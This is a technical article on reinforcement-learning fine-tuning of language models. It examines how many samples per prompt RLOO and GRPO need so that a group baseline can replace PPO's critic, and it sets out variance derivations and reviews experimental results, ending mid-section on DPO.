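# Samples per prompt as the price of removing the critic in REINFORCE-style fine-tuning

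## How a group of samples takes the place of a value network

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a program that checks, for example, whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct. Policy gradient methods use a limited number of sampled answers to estimate the direction in weight space that raises the average reward.

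REINFORCE's gradient estimate is noisy, and the usual remedy is to compare each reward with a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which early work on human feedback made standard, trains a second network, called the critic or value network, to supply the baseline. Two later algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), have no critic. They sample several answers to the same prompt and build the baseline from the rewards of those answers. Removing the critic in this way therefore requires several samples per prompt, and researchers disagree about how large that number, K (also written k, G or n), should be.

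### One policy gradient update

Take a single prompt x, for instance an algebra problem. The policy writes an answer y one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

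Here θ stands for the policy's weights. One reward r(x, y) arrives after the last token, and training should raise its expected value J(θ). The awkward part is that the reward is just a number attached to a finished text, so backpropagation cannot run from it to the weights. The standard way round is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses to turn the gradient into an average over the policy's own answers. For one prompt:

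$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Sampling can estimate an average, so the gradient can be estimated from sampled answers. The REINFORCE estimator draws an answer, scores it, computes the gradient of its log-probability by ordinary backpropagation, and multiplies that gradient by the reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave the estimator its name. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws equals the true gradient, but any single draw can be far off.

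The formula treats the whole answer as one action with one reward, while PPO treats each token as an action and each unfinished answer as a state. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the coarser view fits language models better because only finished answers receive a reward. The choice matters for the critic, which estimates the value of unfinished answers.

### Why subtracting a baseline does no harm

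Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a prompt between 8 and 10. Training on raw rewards pushes up the probability of every answer the policy samples, including the bad ones, and the policy improves only because good answers get slightly larger pushes. Williams analyzed the simplest case, a unit with two possible outputs that both earn a positive reward. Without a baseline, the unit's weight follows a biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. Any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favor the better output.

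Subtracting a number b(x) from the reward leaves the expected gradient where it was, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]&=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\&=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0\end{aligned}$$

The first line moves b out of the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled answer y. The second line uses the fact that the probabilities add up to one for any weights. The baseline b may depend on the prompt, as in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), and on almost anything else except the answer whose reward it adjusts. That answer's advantage is r − b. Training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

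The proof doesn't show how to choose b, as Williams acknowledged. A running average of all past rewards takes the least computation, but it gives every prompt the same baseline. If the policy solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the running average is 0.5, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 on both. If each prompt's baseline is instead its own success rate, surprising outcomes get larger updates. A correct answer then gets +0.9 on the hard prompt and +0.1 on the easy one, while a wrong answer to the easy prompt gets −0.9.

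Williams mentions a baseline that minimises the variance, and it differs from the expected reward on the prompt. It is harder to estimate, however, and simulations by Peter Dayan suggested only a slight gain in speed from using it. The methods compared here therefore try to estimate the expected reward instead, and the dispute is over how to do that well.

### The critic in PPO

PPO trains a critic, usually another copy of the language model with its output changed, to predict at every token the reward for the finished answer given the text so far. In Lambert's example, an answer earns a reward of 0.73, and the critic's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. The advantage at each token is the actual reward minus the prediction, so it starts at 0.28 and falls to zero. A squared-error loss pulls the critic's predictions toward 0.73. PPO therefore trains the policy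 and the critic at the same time, and the critic's targets keep moving because the policy whose rewards it predicts keeps changing.

PPO implementations compute the advantage with Generalized Advantage Estimation, which has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is the observed reward minus the critic's prediction, as in Lambert's illustration. Lower values replace part of the observed reward with the critic's predictions at later tokens, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient.

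GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which is separate from the critic. To take more than one gradient step on a batch of answers, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping stops a token from contributing gradient once an update has moved this ratio more than a small margin ε away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. On the first step after sampling, the two policies are identical and the ratio is 1, so PPO takes a plain policy gradient step.

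Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO has to keep loaded:

- the policy;
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, which supplies a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from it;
- the reward model;
- the critic.

Only the policy and the critic are trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, raises two objections to the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a heavy memory and compute burden. It may also be hard to train to be accurate at every token, since the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

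### Averaging the other answers

The alternative needs no second network because the policy can simply answer the prompt again. Draw K answers independently, with rewards r₁ to r_K. RLOO gives answer i the average reward of the other K − 1 answers as its baseline:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The other answers are drawn independently, so their average reward does not depend on answer i, and the earlier two-line proof still holds. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement*, justify the estimator in the same way, by noting that the reward of one answer times the log-probability gradient of a different answer averages to zero. Each answer contributes one of the K terms that RLOO averages to estimate the gradient, and it also helps set the baseline for all the others.

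It might seem more natural to subtract the average of the whole group, answer i included. Write r̄ for that average. The other rewards sum to K r̄ − r_i, and therefore

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{K\bar r-r_i}{K-1}=\frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

So the leave-one-out advantage is the mean-centred advantage times K/(K − 1). The mean-centred version breaks the independence condition because the baseline for r_i includes r_i itself, but this only scales the expected gradient by (K − 1)/K and doesn't change its direction. The factor K/(K − 1) is 2 at K = 2, 4/3 at K = 4, and under 1.02 at K = 64. If K is the same for every prompt, adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

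GRPO goes one step further and divides the centred reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

This advantage goes into PPO's clipped loss, with the KL penalty as a separate term. The loss is averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group.

A group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 illustrates all three rules. The group mean is 1/2. For the first answer, the other rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so their mean is 1/3.

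| Answer | Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO | Centred only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1/2 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1/2 | +1 |

The GRPO column uses the population standard deviation, which is 1/2 here. Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by K − 1 instead of K, would give values of about ±0.87. For this group, the rules differ only in scale. They all raise the probability of the first and fourth answers and lower that of the other two.

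Across prompts, though, GRPO differs from RLOO because it divides by the standard deviation, which changes from group to group. If one of four answers is correct, RLOO gives it +1 and each wrong answer −1/3, while GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58. If one of 64 answers is correct, RLOO still gives it +1, but GRPO gives it about +7.9. No single learning rate can compensate for this difference across prompts. GRPO puts extra weight on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division and so returns to the centred rule. He is undecided about this change because the division is a bias, but a hard prompt with a single correct answer may be the one worth learning from.

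In their basic form, RLOO and GRPO assign the same advantage to every token of an answer. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, the sound reasoning before that line gets the same negative advantage as the mistake. A good critic could assign them different advantages. A group of samples can do this only when the intermediate steps are also scored. *DeepSeekMath* includes such a version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

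### Where the leave-one-out baseline came from

The idea is older than its use on language models. Williams allowed for a baseline that adapts to past rewards, a strategy he credited to Richard Sutton's 1984 work. It is less clear who first used the other samples from the same draw as a baseline. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) cites Salimans and Knowles (2014) ahead of the 2019 paper that usually gets the credit. Kool and colleagues say in their 2020 article that they adopted the idea from Mnih and Rezende's (2016) method for training models with hidden variables.

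Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) gave the trick its best-known statement in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They argued that making only one prediction per training example wastes data, and they tested the method on the travelling salesman problem with 20 cities, where a network learns to propose short tours. On their poster, they compare the group baseline with two that need only one sampled tour per problem: the average over the batch and the score of a greedily chosen tour. They report that the multi-sample approach needs less data for the same performance. A year later, they called the estimator "simple yet strong" and said they knew of no recent work that had even included it as a comparison.

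Two papers applied group baselines to language models in February 2024. Ahmadian and colleagues simplified PPO to REINFORCE with the leave-one-out estimator, trained on human preferences, and reported that it beat PPO. *DeepSeekMath* kept PPO's clipped loss but removed the critic. It sampled 64 answers per question and made one update per round of sampling, so the probability ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. This made the method close to REINFORCE with a normalised group baseline. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether a critic would have done better or worse.

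The baseline is "free", in the words of the 2019 title, once the samples exist, but Ahmadian and colleagues note that generating them increases sampling time during training. The group can replace the extra network only if K is at least 2, because with K = 1 the leave-one-out formula divides by zero and the centred advantage is zero whatever the reward. For an update on B prompts, the policy must generate B × K complete answers, and the reward model or checker must score them all, before any weights change.

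## How much noise each additional sample removes

Each additional answer in a group affects gradient noise in two ways. It adds a term to the gradient average, and it improves the baseline for the other answers. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) treats these effects separately. PPO also gets the averaging if it draws several answers per prompt, so only the better baseline substitutes for the critic. The number of samples per prompt, K, needed to replace the critic therefore depends on how quickly the baseline improves as K grows.

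### The error in a leave-one-out baseline

Write μ for the policy's expected reward on a prompt and s² for the variance of the reward on that prompt. A perfect critic would supply μ as the baseline. RLOO supplies the average of K − 1 independent rewards, which equals μ on average and has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(b_i)=\frac{s^2}{K-1}$$

When the reward is 0 or 1 and the pass rate is p, s² is p(1 − p). Venkatraman and colleagues give the formula in this form and work out the worst case, p = 0.5, where the baseline's standard error is 0.19 at K = 8 and 0.13 at K = 16. Doubling K from 8 to 16 therefore lowers the standard error by only 0.06, and if the total number of samples is fixed, it also halves the number of prompts in the batch.

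The formula can also be used to find how accurate a critic must be to match a group of K samples. If a critic's predictions for a prompt have mean squared error e², the advantages have mean square s² + e², because the critic's error is independent of the answer under evaluation. A group of K therefore does as well as a critic with e² = s²/(K − 1). At p = 0.5, a critic does better than a group of eight if its root-mean-square error is below 0.19. At p = 0.02, that threshold is about 0.05, so a critic with an error of 0.19 does much worse than the group.

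### One sample in K pays for the baseline

The reward r_i and its leave-one-out baseline are independent, so their variances add, and the advantage has variance s² + s²/(K − 1) = s²·K/(K − 1). Deriving the noise in the gradient from this takes more care, because the gradient multiplies each advantage by the score, S = ∇log π(y | x), which also varies from answer to answer.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) includes a lemma that the variance of a one-sample gradient equals the mean squared length of the score times the variance of the advantage. The proof assumes that the score and the reward are uncorrelated, which is too strong if taken literally, and a weaker assumption is enough. The expected gradient is the covariance between the score and the reward, so if they were uncorrelated, it would be zero and there would be nothing to learn.

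The derivation that follows is not a theorem from one of the papers, so here are the steps. Let a_i = r_i − μ be the advantage under an exact baseline, g = E[aS] the prompt's expected gradient, and F = E‖S‖² the mean squared length of the score. The RLOO gradient for one prompt splits into two sums:

$$\hat g=\frac1K\sum_i a_iS_i\;-\;\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}a_jS_i$$

The first sum is the gradient that an exact baseline would give. The second comes from the errors in the leave-one-out baselines. Since a and S both average to zero and different answers are independent, the second sum averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the first. Their variances add (the variance of a vector here means the sum over its components):

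$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{\mathbb E[a^2\|S\|^2]-\|g\|^2}{K}+\frac{s^2F+\|g\|^2}{K(K-1)}$$

The result so far is exact. We can approximate it by assuming that the squared advantage and the squared score are uncorrelated, so that E[a²‖S‖²] = s²F, and that ‖g‖² is tiny compared with s²F. The first term then becomes s²F/K and the second becomes s²F/(K(K − 1)), so they sum to s²F/(K − 1). With an exact baseline, the total would be s²F/K.

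K samples with RLOO carry about the same within-prompt noise as K − 1 samples with an exact value for the prompt, so estimating the baseline uses up the equivalent of one sample. This is easier to see in the group-mean form of RLOO, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives with a divisor of K − 1 instead of K. Sample variance has the same divisor for the same reason, since the mean is estimated from the same samples.

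| K | Standard error of the baseline at p = 0.5 | Noise relative to an exact baseline | Share of samples spent on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 6.3% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 1.02 | 1.6% |

If the number of prompts is fixed, going from K samples per prompt to K + 1 removes 1/K of the remaining within-prompt noise. The third sample removes half of what remains, and the ninth removes an eighth. By K = 8, nearly all of the gain from another sample comes from averaging, which would also help a method with a critic. Venkatraman and colleagues use this argument to predict that much larger groups would not favour the group mean over a critic, though they tested only groups of four and eight.

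Both assumptions can fail. One fails for Williams's unit when its two possible outputs are equally likely, because ‖g‖² is then as large as s²F, and the rule of K − 1 is useless. With an exact baseline, either output moves the weight by the same amount in the same direction, so there is no noise, but RLOO with two samples gives a zero update whenever the outputs coincide, which is half the time. But a language model has billions of weights and a huge number of possible answers, so the expected gradient on one prompt is probably a small part of what a single sample produces. The other assumption fails if surprising rewards tend to come with large scores, as they might when a hard prompt gets a rare correct answer. The noise from the answers is then larger than s²F/K, and the baseline's share of the total is below 1/K.

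The algebra also doesn't carry over exactly to GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes each advantage depend on all the rewards in a more complicated way. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the noise still shrinks as 1/K under a mild condition on how much one answer can change the prompt's gradient. This result covers the effect of averaging but doesn't establish exactly how much noise the baseline adds.

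"Exact value" here means one correct number per prompt. A critic that estimates the expected reward at each token can in principle reduce the noise further, because the expected reward changes as the answer is generated. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a better prompt-level baseline may help little with any token after the first.

### Splitting a fixed budget between prompts and samples

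The largest possible K isn't always best, because noise comes from the random draw of prompts in each batch as well as from the sampled answers. A batch with many geometry problems moves the weights in a different direction from one full of algebra, and sampling more answers to the same geometry problems won't average out this difference.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) separates the gradient's variance into noise within prompts and noise between prompts. Its proposition covers a fixed total of N = B × K samples, with K samples for each of B prompts, and a baseline that doesn't depend on those samples. The variance is then the within-prompt noise divided by N, plus K times the between-prompt noise divided by N. Only the second term depends on K, and it grows with K, so the variance is lowest at K = 1, with every sample on a different prompt.

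That conclusion needs a baseline from somewhere else. With RLOO, K = 1 is impossible and small groups pay heavily for their baselines. Let V_w be the within-prompt noise of a single sample with an exact baseline, averaged over prompts, and let V_b be the variance of the expected gradient g from one prompt to another. Replacing the fixed baseline with the leave-one-out one gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)\approx\frac1B\left(V_b+\frac{V_w}{K-1}\right)=\frac1N\left(K\,V_b+\frac{K}{K-1}\,V_w\right)$$

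Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives V_b = V_w/(K − 1)², and so the least noisy group size is

$$K^*=1+\sqrt{V_w/V_b}$$

Suppose V_w = 49·V_b. Then the square root of V_w/V_b is 7, and the best group size is 8. The table shows the noise, in units of V_b/N, for several ways of dividing 1,024 samples.

| K | Prompts B | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
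| 2 | 512 | 2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 52.3 | 68.3 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 50.6 | 82.6 |
| 64 | 16 | 64 | 49.8 | 113.8 |

The curve is flat near its minimum. Groups of 4 or 16 need only 7 or 8% more samples than groups of 8 to reach the same noise, while groups of 2 need 56% more and groups of 64 need 78% more. A practitioner who misjudges V_w/V_b by a factor of four therefore loses little. (The small-gradient assumption does little damage in this example either: restoring the ‖g‖² terms at K = 8 changes the total by under 2%, if the gradient averaged over all prompts is negligible.)

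An exact baseline that required no extra compute would allow K = 1, with a total of 50. This is 22% below the best group's total, and is the most that any prompt-level baseline could save in this example. For any ratio of V_b to V_w, RLOO with two samples per prompt has exactly twice the noise of one sample per prompt with an exact baseline, since K = 2 gives 2V_b + 2V_w. A perfect prompt-level baseline can therefore at most halve the samples needed, compared with a well-chosen group size.

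In *OBLR-PO*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) derive a simpler formula, in which the variance falls as 1/(B × K) regardless of how the samples are split between B and K. Their proof adds the samples' covariances as if the samples were all independent. But two answers to the same prompt are independent only given that prompt, and they share its expected gradient. The formula is correct if K = 1 or V_b is zero, but it can't guide the choice of K.

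### What the measurements say about the ratio

The answer depends on V_w/V_b, which varies with the model, the prompts and the stage of training. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), is the most direct study. The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches help little because the gradient is already accurate enough. Below it, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed.

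Bansal and colleagues extend a 2018 model by McCandlish and colleagues, which predicts this point from gradient noise, to a GRPO-style objective. They split the noise into inter-prompt and intra-prompt terms, the V_b and V_w above. In their experiments the intra-prompt term dominates, and the batch size that matters is approximately the total number of samples, B × K. This suggests choosing the total first and then deciding how to divide it between prompts and samples per prompt.

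Knowing that within-prompt noise dominates isn't enough to determine K, though. At a ratio of 9, 90% of the noise from a single sample is within-prompt, and the formula gives K = 4. At a ratio of 1,000, it gives K of about 33.

They also examine sample reuse, in which a trainer makes several updates from answers that an older policy generated. They model reuse as extra intra-prompt noise that grows as the policy drifts, and find that it raises the critical batch size substantially. If that carries over to the split, the best group size should be larger with reuse. In the example, a fourfold increase in V_w would raise the best K from 8 to 15.

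Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems, dividing 1,024 samples per update into either 128 prompts with 8 answers each or 64 prompts with 16. The two runs learned at about the same rate per sample and had similar gradient norms, and the same was true when they repeated the comparison with 2,048 samples. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues, but the test isn't very sensitive. Two group sizes K₁ and K₂ have equal noise when V_w/V_b = (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1), which is 105 for groups of 8 and 16, and even at a ratio of 49 the variances differ by only 7%. At a ratio of 9, the gradient norm would have been about a fifth larger with groups of 16, so the result counts against ratios that low on this data.

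The same paper shows how large the noise is compared with the signal. When noise dominates, the norm of the measured gradient should fall as one over the square root of the batch size. Li and colleagues found almost that slope between 64 and 1,024 prompts per update, with eight answers per prompt. The slope flattened at the top of their range, where doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts cut the norm to 0.82 of its value instead of the 0.71 that pure noise would give. Those two numbers would put the point where signal and noise are equal at roughly 30,000 samples per update. The estimate is crude because it uses median norms from runs with different learning rates, but it suggests that most practical batches are well within the range where noise dominates.

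Choi and colleagues made a different comparison, and their result at first seems contradictory. Using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they compared sampling one answer per prompt with sampling eight answers per prompt for an eighth as many prompts. Each prompt's baseline was fixed at its pass rate over eight earlier answers, so the quality of the baseline was the same in both runs. The gradient was noisier with eight answers per prompt at every update, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. They estimated noise from the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps, and they note that this isn't the exact variance.

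The finding is compatible with most of the noise coming from variation within prompts. With a fixed baseline and V_w = 49·V_b, 98% of a single sample's noise is within-prompt, yet K = 1 is still consistently better, with total noise of 50 compared with 57 for eight answers per prompt. The experiment also shows the effect of the prompt mix. Prompts from different domains produce gradients in more varied directions, so V_b is larger and the best group size is smaller. A filtered set of mathematics problems, like the one Li and colleagues used, probably tolerates larger groups than a mixture of code, tables and logic puzzles.

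Choi and colleagues also trained on such a mixture with 512 samples per update. On Qwen3-4B, RLOO with 256 prompts and two answers each averaged 56.4 across 17 benchmarks, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 56.8 with 64 prompts and eight answers each. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, RLOO averaged 48.3 and DAPO 48.0. If noise alone determined the scores, averages this close would imply a ratio near 7. That estimate is shaky because DAPO also normalises its advantages and filters its prompts, but the results make a ratio in the hundreds unlikely on that data.

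### A baseline with less noise than the expected reward

So far the target has been μ, and not the variance-minimising baseline that Williams mentioned. The variance of the gradient depends on the baseline b through E[(r − b)²‖S‖²], and this is smallest at

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\|S\|^2\,r\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

Huang and colleagues prove this and call the result a gradient-weighted baseline. It is an average reward that gives more weight to answers with larger scores, and it equals μ when reward and squared score are uncorrelated.

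Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that wrong answers have twice the mean squared score of correct ones, perhaps because they are longer and each token adds to the score. The best baseline is then 1/3 instead of 1/2, and using it reduces the noise by 11%. That is close to the 12.5% that a group of eight loses by not having an exact baseline. If correct and wrong answers have the same mean squared score, the noise doesn't fall at all.

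The weights are inconvenient in practice because this baseline needs the length of each answer's own score vector, while a trainer normally computes one gradient for a whole batch. The trainer also has to estimate the weighted average from the other K − 1 answers, and uneven weights make the estimate noisier than a plain mean.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on two Qwen3 base models, using K = 8 and 128 prompts per update for 60 updates. On the 4-billion-parameter model, their method matched or beat GRPO, PPO and RLOO on all five mathematics benchmarks. The largest gap was on AMC23, where it scored 55.0% against 42.5% for RLOO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, RLOO scored 55.0% on AMC23 and their method 47.5%. Each AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so these gaps are five problems and three problems. Their method also changes the learning rate at every update, so the comparison doesn't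 isolate the effect of the baseline. These results give little reason to think that the choice between μ and b* matters much at K = 8.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Reducing gradient noise speeds up learning only if the optimiser also takes larger steps. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of prompts per update from 128 to 256 without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more samples to reach the same score. When they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of two, learning per sample stayed about the same. Comparisons between group sizes can go wrong in the same way if the number of prompts and the learning rate both stay fixed, because the total batch then grows with K.

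Huang and colleagues derive, for plain gradient ascent rather than Adam, how the best learning rate depends on noise. If R is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of one sample's gradient, the best rate for a batch of N samples is proportional to NR/(1 + NR). For small batches, it grows roughly in proportion to N. At N = 1/R it is half its maximum, and doubling the batch from there raises it by only a third. The noise that each extra sample removes therefore matters less as the batch grows.

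In mathematics training, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. This is consistent with the expectation that a difference in baseline quality should matter mainly where noise limits learning. Research on language model pre-training gives a reason for caution about this reasoning, however. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* argues that predicting the useful batch size from gradient noise requires strong assumptions.

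V_w and V_b also change as pass rates change during training. When a prompt's pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.95, its reward variance falls from 0.25 to below 0.05. The best K for a batch at the start of training may not be the best at the end, and using a single K for every prompt is already a compromise. The paper on group distributionally robust optimisation gives more samples to classes of prompts with noisier gradients. If noise is proportional to s² and only averaging matters, the least noisy allocation gives each prompt samples in proportion to s, so a prompt at p = 0.5 should get about 2.3 times as many as one at p = 0.95. The averages over prompts also do not show which groups have a zero update because every sample gets the same reward.

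The formula treats prompts as independent sources of noise, but they share one set of weights, and an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. A variance formula can't detect this interference because it measures how far an update strays from the average gradient, not how the average gradient affects each prompt. Interference also limits the case for GRPO's normalisation. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues argue that a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply its gradient changes as the weights move, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a suitable step size. They prove faster convergence than unnormalised REINFORCE, but only for prompts whose gradients are close to orthogonal. They checked the effect on synthetic tasks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

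The budget here is measured in samples. Whether a baseline is worth one sample in eight depends on how long the answers are and how many resources it takes to train a critic.

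## The case for two to four samples per prompt

People who draw only two to four answers per prompt accept that larger groups have less gradient noise. They argue that the noise left after a few samples does little harm because fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes competent answers. They also argue that the compute for further samples is better used on other prompts or saved. Ahmadian and colleagues made the argument about noise in 2024 and compared K = 2 with K = 4 samples per prompt.

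### What pre-training does to the noise

REINFORCE had a bad reputation for text generation because each token is chosen from tens of thousands of options. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that the studies behind this reputation started from random or weakly trained models. In a fine-tuned Llama-7B with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of an answer, the most likely token at each step has about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together have over 90%. They conclude that large, erratic updates are unlikely in this setting.

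A short calculation gives an idea of how much this helps. Take the score of a single token with respect to the model's raw outputs (the numbers it turns into probabilities). Its mean squared length is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2=1-\sum_a\pi_a^2$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For a policy that picks tokens uniformly, this is almost exactly 1. If the top token has probability 0.6 on average, the average of the sum lies between 0.36 and 0.6, so the mean squared length is between 0.40 and 0.64. Concentration therefore reduces this part of the noise by as much as drawing 1.6 to 2.5 times as many samples would. That is useful but not dramatic, and it ignores how the network's weights affect its outputs. It also has to be squared with the measurements by Li and colleagues, in which noise still dominated the gradient at hundreds of prompts per update.

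Pre-training probably helps more by making samples differ in quality. A competent model writes some answers that are clearly better than others, so even two samples are often informative. When a randomly initialized model writes gibberish, every sample gets about the same reward, so comparing them provides almost no signal.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested whether reducing noise helped PPO. They trained Llama-7B using PPO with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, where a lower λ reduces noise but adds bias. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ fell. This is evidence against accepting bias to reduce noise. It is weaker evidence about K, since a larger group reduces noise without adding bias and requires only more compute.

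### Two samples against four on human preferences

The main experiments used two datasets of human preferences. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic-HH contains conversations in which an assistant should be helpful and harmless. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on both and Llama-7B on HH only. For each pairing of dataset and base model, every method used the same reward model. On 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, with a plain average in the last column.

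| Method | K | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| Policy gradient with a critic, no clipping | not stated | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO | not stated | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 |

Going from one sample to two raised the average by 6.7 points, and going from two to four raised it by 0.6. K = 4 was 3.7 points better than K = 2 on TL;DR but 3.9 points worse on HH with Pythia, and these changes largely cancel in the average. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error in the evaluation alone gives each of these changes a standard error of about two points, and the average change a standard error of about 1.2. The data are therefore compatible with no gain from the third and fourth samples, or with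 a gain of two or three points.

All runs on a given dataset and model used the same batch size and number of steps. The batch size appears to count prompts, because Ahmadian and colleagues note that K = 2 uses half as many samples as K = 4 at the same step count. Going from K = 1 to K = 2 therefore adds a prompt-specific baseline and also doubles the data. Going from K = 2 to K = 4 doubled the data again and, by the K − 1 rule, removed about two thirds of the within-prompt noise, but the average barely changed. I think this is the paper's best evidence for small groups.

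There are two reasons for caution. The batches were already large, at 512 prompts for Pythia and 2,048 for Llama, so there was less noise left to remove. And every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the lowest value tried, so the runs with K = 4 didn't use their less noisy gradients to support a higher learning rate.

Results also depend on how a method uses its samples. RAFT, another method in the comparison, draws K answers and trains only on the best one. With K = 4 it averaged 59.5, below RLOO with K = 2, because RLOO also learns from the worse answer.

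The PPO row is weaker evidence. The appendix doesn't list the number of answers PPO drew per prompt. If it drew one, as is usual, RLOO with K = 4 trained on four times as much data. PPO's answers on HH with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 58.6 for RLOO with K = 2, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. The policy gradient run without clipping also had a critic but scored 20 points higher than PPO on the same task, so having a critic can't explain most of PPO's deficit there.

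That run is a fairer test of the critic, which still performed no better than a single moving average shared by all prompts. A prompt-specific baseline should have helped, so the critic had probably learned little. The appendix lists no separate tuning for the critic.

Answer length complicates the comparison further. Among the five methods in the table, those with longer average answers also had higher win rates on HH with Llama. The averages ranged from 16.5 tokens for PPO to 60.6 for RLOO with K = 4. GPT-4 may have rated longer answers as more helpful because of their length. Length can't fully explain the win rates, though, because a model trained with another method, DPO, averaged 104 tokens and won 61.9% of the time.

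### A group as a collection of pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and each pair's weight shrinks once the model ranks it correctly.

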